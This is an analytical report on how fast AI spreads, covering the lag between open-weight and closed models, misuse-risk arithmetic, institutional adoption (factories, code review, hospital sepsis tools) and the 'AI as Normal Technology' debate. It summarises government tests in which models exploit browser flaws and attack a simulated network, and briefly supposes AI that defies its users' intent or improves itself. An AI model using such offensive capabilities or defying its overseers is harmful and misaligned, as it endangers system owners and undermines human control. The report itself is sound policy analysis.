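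A lag measured in months can also obscure a difference in kind between what open-weight and closed models can do. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which did better than any earlier open-weight model they had tested. They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. By the end of October, it was no longer safe to assume that only closed models had the most dangerous ability, though that had been a reasonable conclusion in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

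### The lag on consumer hardware

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips in the cloud. An attacker can rent such chips too, but the rental company might notice the misuse or cut off the customer. An attacker whose model runs on a single gaming card doesn't need a rental company, which removes this last point of control.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It calculated that an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at roughly half a byte each. It then fitted one trend line to the best models within the card's limits and another to frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and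 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

This estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The calculation also allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text, while reasoning models could already produce answers averaging 20,000. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on an RTX 5090 in about 18 months, or late 2027. He called this conservative. Since GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, his forecast implies a lag of nearly two years, about twice the top of Epoch AI's range. That is still much shorter than the 8.4 years that the person with $10,000 would have to wait to train a model.

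### Why the number of capable actors matters

Few organisations can train a large model from scratch. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times what GPT-4 took. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can run a model, but they far outnumber those who can train one.

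A simple calculation shows why that count matters even if hardly anyone intends harm. Suppose each actor with a certain model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm with it in a given year. If these chances are independent, so that one actor's success or failure doesn't affect the odds for any other, the chance that at least one of N actors causes serious harm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

If each actor with the ability independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 actors, 9.5% for 1,000, and 63% for 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is illustrative, because no one knows the real chance per actor. But 10,000 people are about 0.003% of the US population, far too few to show up in a survey of AI use.

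When each actor's chance of causing harm is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances, even if some actors are more dangerous than others. A few determined criminals may therefore account for most of the risk, even among thousands of harmless hobbyists. Downloads can increase greatly without a large increase in risk if most of the new users are harmless.

Independence is a stronger assumption. Many attackers might rely on the same unpatched flaw, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all 10,000 succeed or none do, the chance of any harm is only 1 in 10,000, but the harm would be enormous. Real attackers probably fall between this extreme and full independence. If so, 63% is too high an estimate of the chance of any harm, but the expected number of harmful actors is still one.

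### Having a model and doing harm with it

A person who has a capable model may still be unable to do much damage with it. Bernardi and colleagues describe the steps between the creation of an ability and its wider impact. After a developer creates the ability, it becomes available to various users. They call this step "diffusion", meaning capability spread. Someone then uses the ability in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and this leads to a wider impact. In their example, which could fail at each step, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, tricks someone into giving access to its files, and sells the stolen designs to a hostile government.

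Tests of models usually cover only part of this sequence. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But UK AISI and CAISI point out that the network had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. They conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it initial access, a much more limited ability than breaking into a well-run bank.

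The objection is more persuasive for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Once a model is free to download, the limiting process is getting whatever else an actor needs to do damage. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and suppliers can refuse to sell to them. An attacker with a hacking model needs a network connection and some money for computing. The breaches at South Korean banks that the House chairmen described suggest that some attackers already get past the later steps, and Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The objection is therefore a good reason to use a small chance per actor in the calculation above, and different chances for different harms, but not to set the chance at zero.

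Bernardi and colleagues want governments to work on those later steps. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability while taking as given that it exists and how far it has spread. The comparison they draw is with climate policy, where cutting emissions deals with the source and building sea walls deals with the consequences. Their measures fall under three headings:

- *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, for example by making staff contact details difficult to find or by punishing offenders.
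- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails or by limiting who can open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after an attack succeeds, for example through backup systems and rapid repair plans for a power grid.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that avoidance and defence cut each actor's chance of causing serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The chance that at least one of 10,000 actors does so would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Limiting the ability to 1,000 actors instead would have the same effect. Adaptation still works after a model's weights are public. It also doesn't deny the model to students and scientists who would use it well, whereas restricting the model's knowledge of virology, for example, might.

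### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner addresses how much time there is to prepare by first distinguishing two possible targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most advanced at the time. The other is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Governments can keep track of who builds frontier models because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But any fixed ability gets cheaper every year, so a government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

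Toner therefore rejects indefinite nonproliferation as an answer to misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Export controls on chips, such as the US AI diffusion rule, can limit who builds the largest clusters, but Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen defences in advance. For cyberattacks, this could mean helping operators of power and water systems rework their security. For biological threats, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

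The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which may be before any developer releases a model that has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. It therefore isn't identical to the lag between closed and open models. Companies can lengthen the buffer at either end. They make it start earlier by testing how much their models help people with dangerous tasks and sharing the results. They make it end later by holding off on releasing the weights of new frontier models, a delay that Toner supports. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

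The buffer has been short for cyberattacks. AISI, which likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, measures it at 4 to 7 months. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but a hospital or water utility that has to replace old equipment may need years. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short for the work required, especially if several new threats arrive together. The buffer could also vanish without any new release, if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no advance notice.

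## Institutional integration: how organisations rebuild work around AI

Hospitals and water utilities are slow to strengthen their defences for much the same reason they are slow to make full use of AI. Both tasks require changing equipment, procedures and jobs, and one change often has to wait for another. An employee can paste a letter into a chatbot without any of these changes, but her employer has to make them if it wants to build its work around AI.

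### What an organisation has to change

Consider an insurance company that wants AI to settle claims for damaged cars. It has roughly eight things to do, though not always in this order:

1. Find or build a product that fits the task. A general chatbot can write a polite letter, but it can't look up a policy or send a payment until someone connects it to the company's systems.
2. Put the data in order. Old claims may exist only as scanned forms, and the files may record what the company paid but not why.
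3. Collect tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but have never written down, such as which garages pad their bills.
4. Redesign the workflow. If the AI drafts a decision in a minute and the draft then waits nine days for a supervisor's signature, the customer gets the money hardly any sooner.
5. Change staff roles. People who used to decide claims now check decisions or hear appeals, and they need training for it.
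6. Buy the system. The company has to check its security and agree with the supplier on what happens if the model changes or disappears.
7. Settle who is liable when the AI wrongly rejects a claim.
8. Get legal permission, for example if insurance law requires a person to make or explain the decision.

A few specialists at head office can't do this work for everyone, because ordinary staff hold so much of the necessary knowledge. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that Louisville's city government looks for employees in each department who are interested in AI, gives them tools and training, and encourages the capable ones to lead its use in their own area.

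The insurer can do the first five things largely by itself, and would have to do them even if there were no legal obstacles. The others involve outsiders. It can agree with its supplier on who pays for mistakes, but a court may assign liability differently when a customer sues, and only a legislature or regulator can lift a legal requirement. Some collective steps have little to do with law. One hospital can check a medical model on its own patients, but several hospitals have to agree on what counts as a case and compare their results to learn whether the model works elsewhere.

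### The electric factory

The economic historian Paul David studied why electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories that the motors entered. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

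Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. For years, owners mostly used them as substitutes for steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines.

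The large gains from electrifying factories came with "unit drive", where each machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and a firm could alter one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1% a year.

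Most of the delay before the 1920s came from old factories that still worked. Owners had no reason to tear them down just for a new layout, and many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build new ones. They also needed cheap electricity, which no factory owner could arrange alone. Its price fell substantially after 1914–17, as utilities built large central power stations and connected their networks. David and Wright attribute this partly to political changes that freed utilities from most regulation by town governments and helped them raise capital.

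Electrification was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories.

The forty years are a poor forecast for AI, because an insurer can redesign its claims process without putting up a new building. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts slow physical technologies with quick digital ones. A factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and sixty years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots, while Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users. But Facebook's users didn't have to reorganise anything. David's account is more useful as a warning against measuring change by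 counting motors, because a survey in 1900 could have found electricity in many factories that still worked as they had under steam.

### How far American firms have got

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular survey of businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%.

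The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose one firm employs 55 people and nine others employ five each. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% by number of firms and 55% by employment. That doesn't mean 55% of workers use AI, since the large firm might use it only in its marketing department.

Most adopters do use it narrowly. The survey asked about 15 functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The share of all firms that used it in more than three is therefore

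0.18 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. This is a measure of breadth, and a firm can depend heavily on AI in a single function. A call centre that lets AI answer most of its calls would not be among the 8%, while a firm that dabbles in five functions would. The 8% also counts a corner shop and a national bank equally, so firms with broad use probably employ well over 8% of workers.

Among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Bonney and colleagues report that distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions least likely to involve AI. A failure in those functions could stop goods from reaching customers, whereas a marketing department can usually manage without AI for a week. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with tasks and didn't replace any.

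About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, roughly 10% of those asked. Most of the questions concern ordinary business conditions such as revenue and demand, so the low response rate is less worrying than it would be for a survey only about AI, which AI enthusiasts would be more likely to answer.

The survey's question changed in autumn 2025, which can mislead anyone looking for a trend. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said yes in September. When the Census Bureau asked in November about use in any business function, the figure was 17.3%, as Goldschlag points out. Growth has been modest under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May, with no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

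Other surveys find many more adopters. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in which 69% of firms used AI. The difference is probably partly due to which firms the researchers asked. But nearly nine in ten of the executives had seen little measurable effect on productivity or employment. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation, which is that employees can use AI widely and informally while productivity hardly changes, if their organisations haven't made the accompanying investments and changes.

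### Software, the fastest case

Software companies can rebuild work around AI more easily than most organisations because their product is already text on a computer and programmers took to AI early. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one mid-sized company asked its engineers to double their output within a year. He chose to measure output by the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into a program, normally after colleagues have reviewed them.

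*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but reached that level only in the tenth month. Very little changed when the company ordered developers to use AI. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, doubling after about nine months.

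AI may not have caused all of this gain, since the developers chose when to start using it. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they put the gain at about 1.5 times. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%. He and colleagues consider these estimates too low, because the methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. They also consider the company close to a best case, since it paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

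Reviewing soon became the bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Instead of finding more human reviewers, it mostly turned to automated ones:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

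Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years.

The company's older code also limited the gains, much as the old factories had. Developers' output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

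Merging a change is still some way from giving customers a new product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens at each stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The further a stage was from writing code, the smaller the effect:

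| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model of weak links, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How much AI helps then depends on how easily one can stand in for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not easily at all. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, the formula is

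Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where X is the code arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, output still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but for any weights the gain has a ceiling as long as the human part stays fixed.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the human part of the work shrank because managers let AI do much of the reviewing. A bottleneck of this kind lasts only as long as an organisation requires a person at that stage. Managers can drop that requirement far faster than factory owners could rebuild a factory, and here they did so within months to meet a target that measured only output.

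Counting releases may also understate the gains, since some releases contain more improvements than others, and the GitHub data leave out much of the software that companies write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps has not grown in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. If users are slow to find them, the bottleneck lies outside the software companies, and they can't remove it by reorganising.

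### Predictions about people

Institutions may not be especially slow to use AI in high-stakes decisions, even though jailing the wrong person is harder to undo than a bad change to software. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and compiles 47 applications of what it calls predictive optimisation. In these applications, an institution uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Courts use such predictions to set bail, for example, and child-welfare agencies use them to choose which families to investigate.

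Wang and colleagues examined eight of the most consequential applications and identified seven recurring flaws. Developers often predict what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Optum's ImpactPro, which helps choose patients for extra care, predicted their healthcare costs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low costs. Developers also train models on one population and sell them for use on another. One tool for pretrial decisions was developed with cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some courts that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in that data. As a result, its risk thresholds led those courts to detain too many people. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can show how it avoids the flaws.

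Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the review with two others, later cited it as evidence of slow diffusion, because most of the applications rely on decades-old statistical techniques. That is a fair point about how quickly institutions take up new methods, but an institution can come to depend on an old method without checking it properly, and the method's age does not make the resulting decisions safer.

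The American health-records company Epic, for example, made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic had claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, outside researchers measured 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. AUCs measured elsewhere ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

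In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, and hospitals can tune this version using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version outperformed the first in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

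Even so, each hospital has a lot to work out for itself. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare at 37. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour before the laboratory had produced a count. Hospitals that want warnings for those patients would need to draw and test blood faster, which depends on staffing and laboratories rather than on AI.

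Staff have to respond to 21 to 35 of the tool's alerts for every patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts and having nurses, or staff in team meetings, sort out the false ones. They did not test whether the tool saves lives.

The first version reached hundreds of hospitals quickly because they could buy it from the supplier of their existing record system, and many hospitals put such tools to work without testing them locally. The slow parts of integration would have made the tool safe and useful, but a hospital can skip them and still depend on the tool.

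### Harms that depend on integration

Some harms can happen only when an institution acts on an AI system's output. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues recount that its use led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, in many cases because of incorrect data, and left families with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. A private citizen could have made the same false predictions with the same algorithm without harming anyone. The predictions caused this damage only because the government treated them as grounds for demanding money and gave people no way to contest the result.

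Job losses also seem to depend more on integration than on individual use. In the Census data, firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested in changing their operations. Once Bonney and colleagues controlled for those factors, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts. Only 2% of firms have reported AI-related cuts so far, and the correlation doesn't establish that integration caused them. But if the pattern holds, the number of workers who use chatbots is a poor guide to when job losses will come.

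Relying on the same supplier also exposes hospitals to a shared risk. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. Local tuning makes the model behave somewhat differently in each hospital, but a faulty update from Epic could still affect hundreds of them on the same day.

Such harms are hard to reverse because the old way of working disappears. Wong and colleagues would have liked a cleaner test, with both versions of the sepsis model running silently and no alerts shown to doctors, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in 2025, four years after researchers had shown how poorly it could perform. Some American factories likewise kept turning their overhead shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

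Replacing one model with another is usually much easier than going back to working without AI. DoorDash expected to be able to switch models within months. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and nearly a third of all pull requests received no human review. If that company had to give up AI altogether, its engineers would first have to learn how much of their own product works.

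Institutions sometimes stop using tools they have adopted. Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, after journalists reported on racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Its social workers could presumably still make those decisions themselves. An agency that had dismissed the staff who made them would have had to hire and train replacements before it could switch the tool off.

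## Which meaning the normal-technology thesis relies on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the normal-technology thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They draw most of their evidence for slow change from institutions such as factories, hospitals and courts. The essay covers topics ranging from job losses to bioweapons, and only some of its arguments depend on AI spreading slowly.

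"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any human). It calls gradual change under human control the median outcome and declines to put probabilities on it.

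### Four stages, and a fifth

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do.
- *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
- *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology.
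- *Diffusion* is "the broader social process through which the level of adoption increases".

Taken alone, the definition of diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology" describes user adoption totaled across a population, as in Rogers's work. But the paper adds that a sufficiently disruptive technology might also require changes to firms, social norms and laws, which is institutional integration. Its use of "diffusion" therefore covers two of the word's three meanings. It calls the third, capability spread, "proliferation", and does not use the word "diffusion" in discussing misuse.

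They later separated the two meanings they had combined. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish the time individuals need to learn and adapt from the structural, organisational and legal changes that often require collective action. They write that users change their habits slowly but predictably, whereas nobody can predict when an institution will reform. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

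Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software for each stage. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with AI, and the last stage, which he calls adaptation, is "extreme personalization". Anyone can already make a simple app, but a world in which people expect software made just for them would presumably need different companies, prices and habits.

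### Where the decades come from

The claim that diffusion takes decades relies mainly on "diffusion" in the sense of institutional integration. Narayanan and Kapoor write that diffusion can go only as fast as individuals, organisations and institutions adapt, and conclude that it "occurs over decades, not years". Their main example is factory owners, who took forty years to reorganise around electric motors.

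Their other reasons also concern organisations and the outside world. Much of a firm's knowledge is tacit, so developers may have to learn separately how to make AI useful in each sector, or even in each firm. Privacy worries keep firms from sharing the data that would speed this up. Developers also can't hurry applications in which mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a developer can put a few more cars on the road only after the previous ones have proved safe enough. AlphaZero, by contrast, could learn chess by playing against itself, and within a few hours it played better than any human.

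Evidence on individual use is secondary support for the thesis. "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the 2024 survey's estimate that generative AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. It equates this with a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive. On the same assumption, the 6.3% of work hours that workers reported as AI-assisted in mid-2026 would add about 1.6 points, although the newer series estimates hours differently.

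A survey taken less than two years after ChatGPT's launch can show that people use AI lightly, but not that anything takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write only that it is "quite possible" that people have adopted generative AI much more slowly than they did the PC, depending on the measure. If the newer figures had shown ten times as many assisted hours, they would have refuted the claim of light use but not the argument from electrification, because everyone at a firm can use AI before the firm reorganises anything.

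For high-stakes work, "AI as Normal Technology" relies on its authors' earlier review of systems that predict people's behaviour, most of which used decades-old statistical techniques. The paper attributes this mainly to safety, because developers find it harder to foresee how a complex model will fail. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so its predictions in tests could partly reflect diagnoses that doctors had already made. The paper adds that regulators often enforce caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, and predicts that uptake in high-stakes work will stay slow.

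This evidence concerns the methods that institutions build into their decisions, so it provides little information about what their employees do on their own phones.

### What each claim needs

The thesis includes claims about risk and policy as well as speed. Not all of the risk and policy claims depend on AI spreading slowly, and the case against nonproliferation depends on it spreading quickly.

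| Claim | Main evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change the economy gradually, over decades | Electrification; unwritten knowledge in firms; light use by workers in 2024 | Slow institutional integration, with light individual use as support |
| Uptake in high-stakes work will stay slow | Old statistical methods in most predictive systems; safety regulation | Slow institutional integration |
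| Firms and regulators can keep accidents in check | Self-driving cars; aviation; no known case of rapid uptake in consequential tasks | Institutional integration slow enough for regulators to step in |
| AI that defies its users' intent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones | Cautious institutional integration |
| The main defences against misuse belong outside the model | A model can't tell a marketing email from a fraudulent one | The balance between attack and defence |
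| Governments should reject nonproliferation | Widely known techniques; falling costs | Fast capability spread |
| Governments should invest in resilience | Past improvements in computer security | Institutional integration by defenders, fast enough to keep up with attackers |

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to arguing that slow diffusion gives law time to adapt when they discuss accidents. They accept that safety regulation could fail if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. But they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation hindered it, and they want governments to keep tracking how quickly people adopt new applications.

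But Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that legislators can wait. They write that slow regulation "is a problem even without any future acceleration of the speed of diffusion". Their example is social media, where regulators were slow to act on the algorithms that choose what users see, and researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms do. Anyone who cites the thesis as a reason for delay is taking the first premise of the slow-diffusion argument from Narayanan and Kapoor and adding a conclusion they do not draw.

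Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about accidents comes largely from self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But four companies (these three and Tesla) are a small sample, and a car crash is easy to trace to the car. They acknowledge that some uses of AI will be more like social media, where neither the market nor regulators corrected the problem in time.

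### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such policies can't work for long, because many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich state can easily afford to train a model. Like Toner, they expect monitoring to become impractical as costs fall, and they add that criminals would ignore the licensing rules.

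"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation makes accidents and attacks worse. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction also keeps most outside researchers from examining the models closely.

The first objection gets stronger the faster capabilities spread. If other developers needed thirty years to match a frontier model, a licensing system could provide a generation of safety, which might justify its drawbacks. The 2025 essay gives no figure for the delay. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities "within months". That fits the measured lag of open-weight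 models, which most estimates put at three to eight months. Kapoor and Narayanan thus expect diffusion through the economy to take decades and the spread of capabilities to take months. These views are compatible, but quoting only the first omits how quickly they expect capabilities to spread.

Their alternative is resilience, a term they take from work by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens on emerging technologies. It means a system's capacity to deal with harm, and it requires people to act beforehand so that they can limit the damage later. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

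- protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more open;
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
- measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging open-weight releases and having several regulators instead of one.

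They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend the last one cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

The normal-technology thesis places most defences against misuse outside the model, because the model lacks the context to recognise an attack. A criminal planning to defraud a company's staff might ask one model to summarise public profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself. An email filter or a browser warning can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

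### The reply to Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the economic half of the thesis. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. Thompson calls the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He worries that AI will learn to improve itself, with each model building a better one, and develop dangerous abilities faster than laws can adapt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%.

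According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson also argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. In his view, this compels governments to take extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

The Knight First Amendment Institute reply separates two arguments that are easy to confuse in the original essay. The argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion. Before a new ability affects employment, someone has to build a product, firms have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. The argument about misuse depends on the balance of offence and defence (whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more) and on how well society can build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow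 process of organizational adoption".

They thereby rule out using slow integration as evidence that misuse is far off. We can't infer from Thompson's figures on growth and employment when a criminal will be able to break into a hospital's computers. Thompson is also consistent in accepting one argument and rejecting the other. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their 2025 guide that the two sets of arguments barely overlap and that a reader could coherently accept just one.

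The remaining dispute is over how governments should respond to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not the attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the need for enriched uranium created a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, then impose similar restrictions on the next powerful digital technology.

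"AI as Normal Technology" cites automated bug-finding as evidence for resilience. Programs that search software for flaws, for example by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs, have outperformed people for years, and attackers can download them for free. Defenders have still gained more than attackers, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems.

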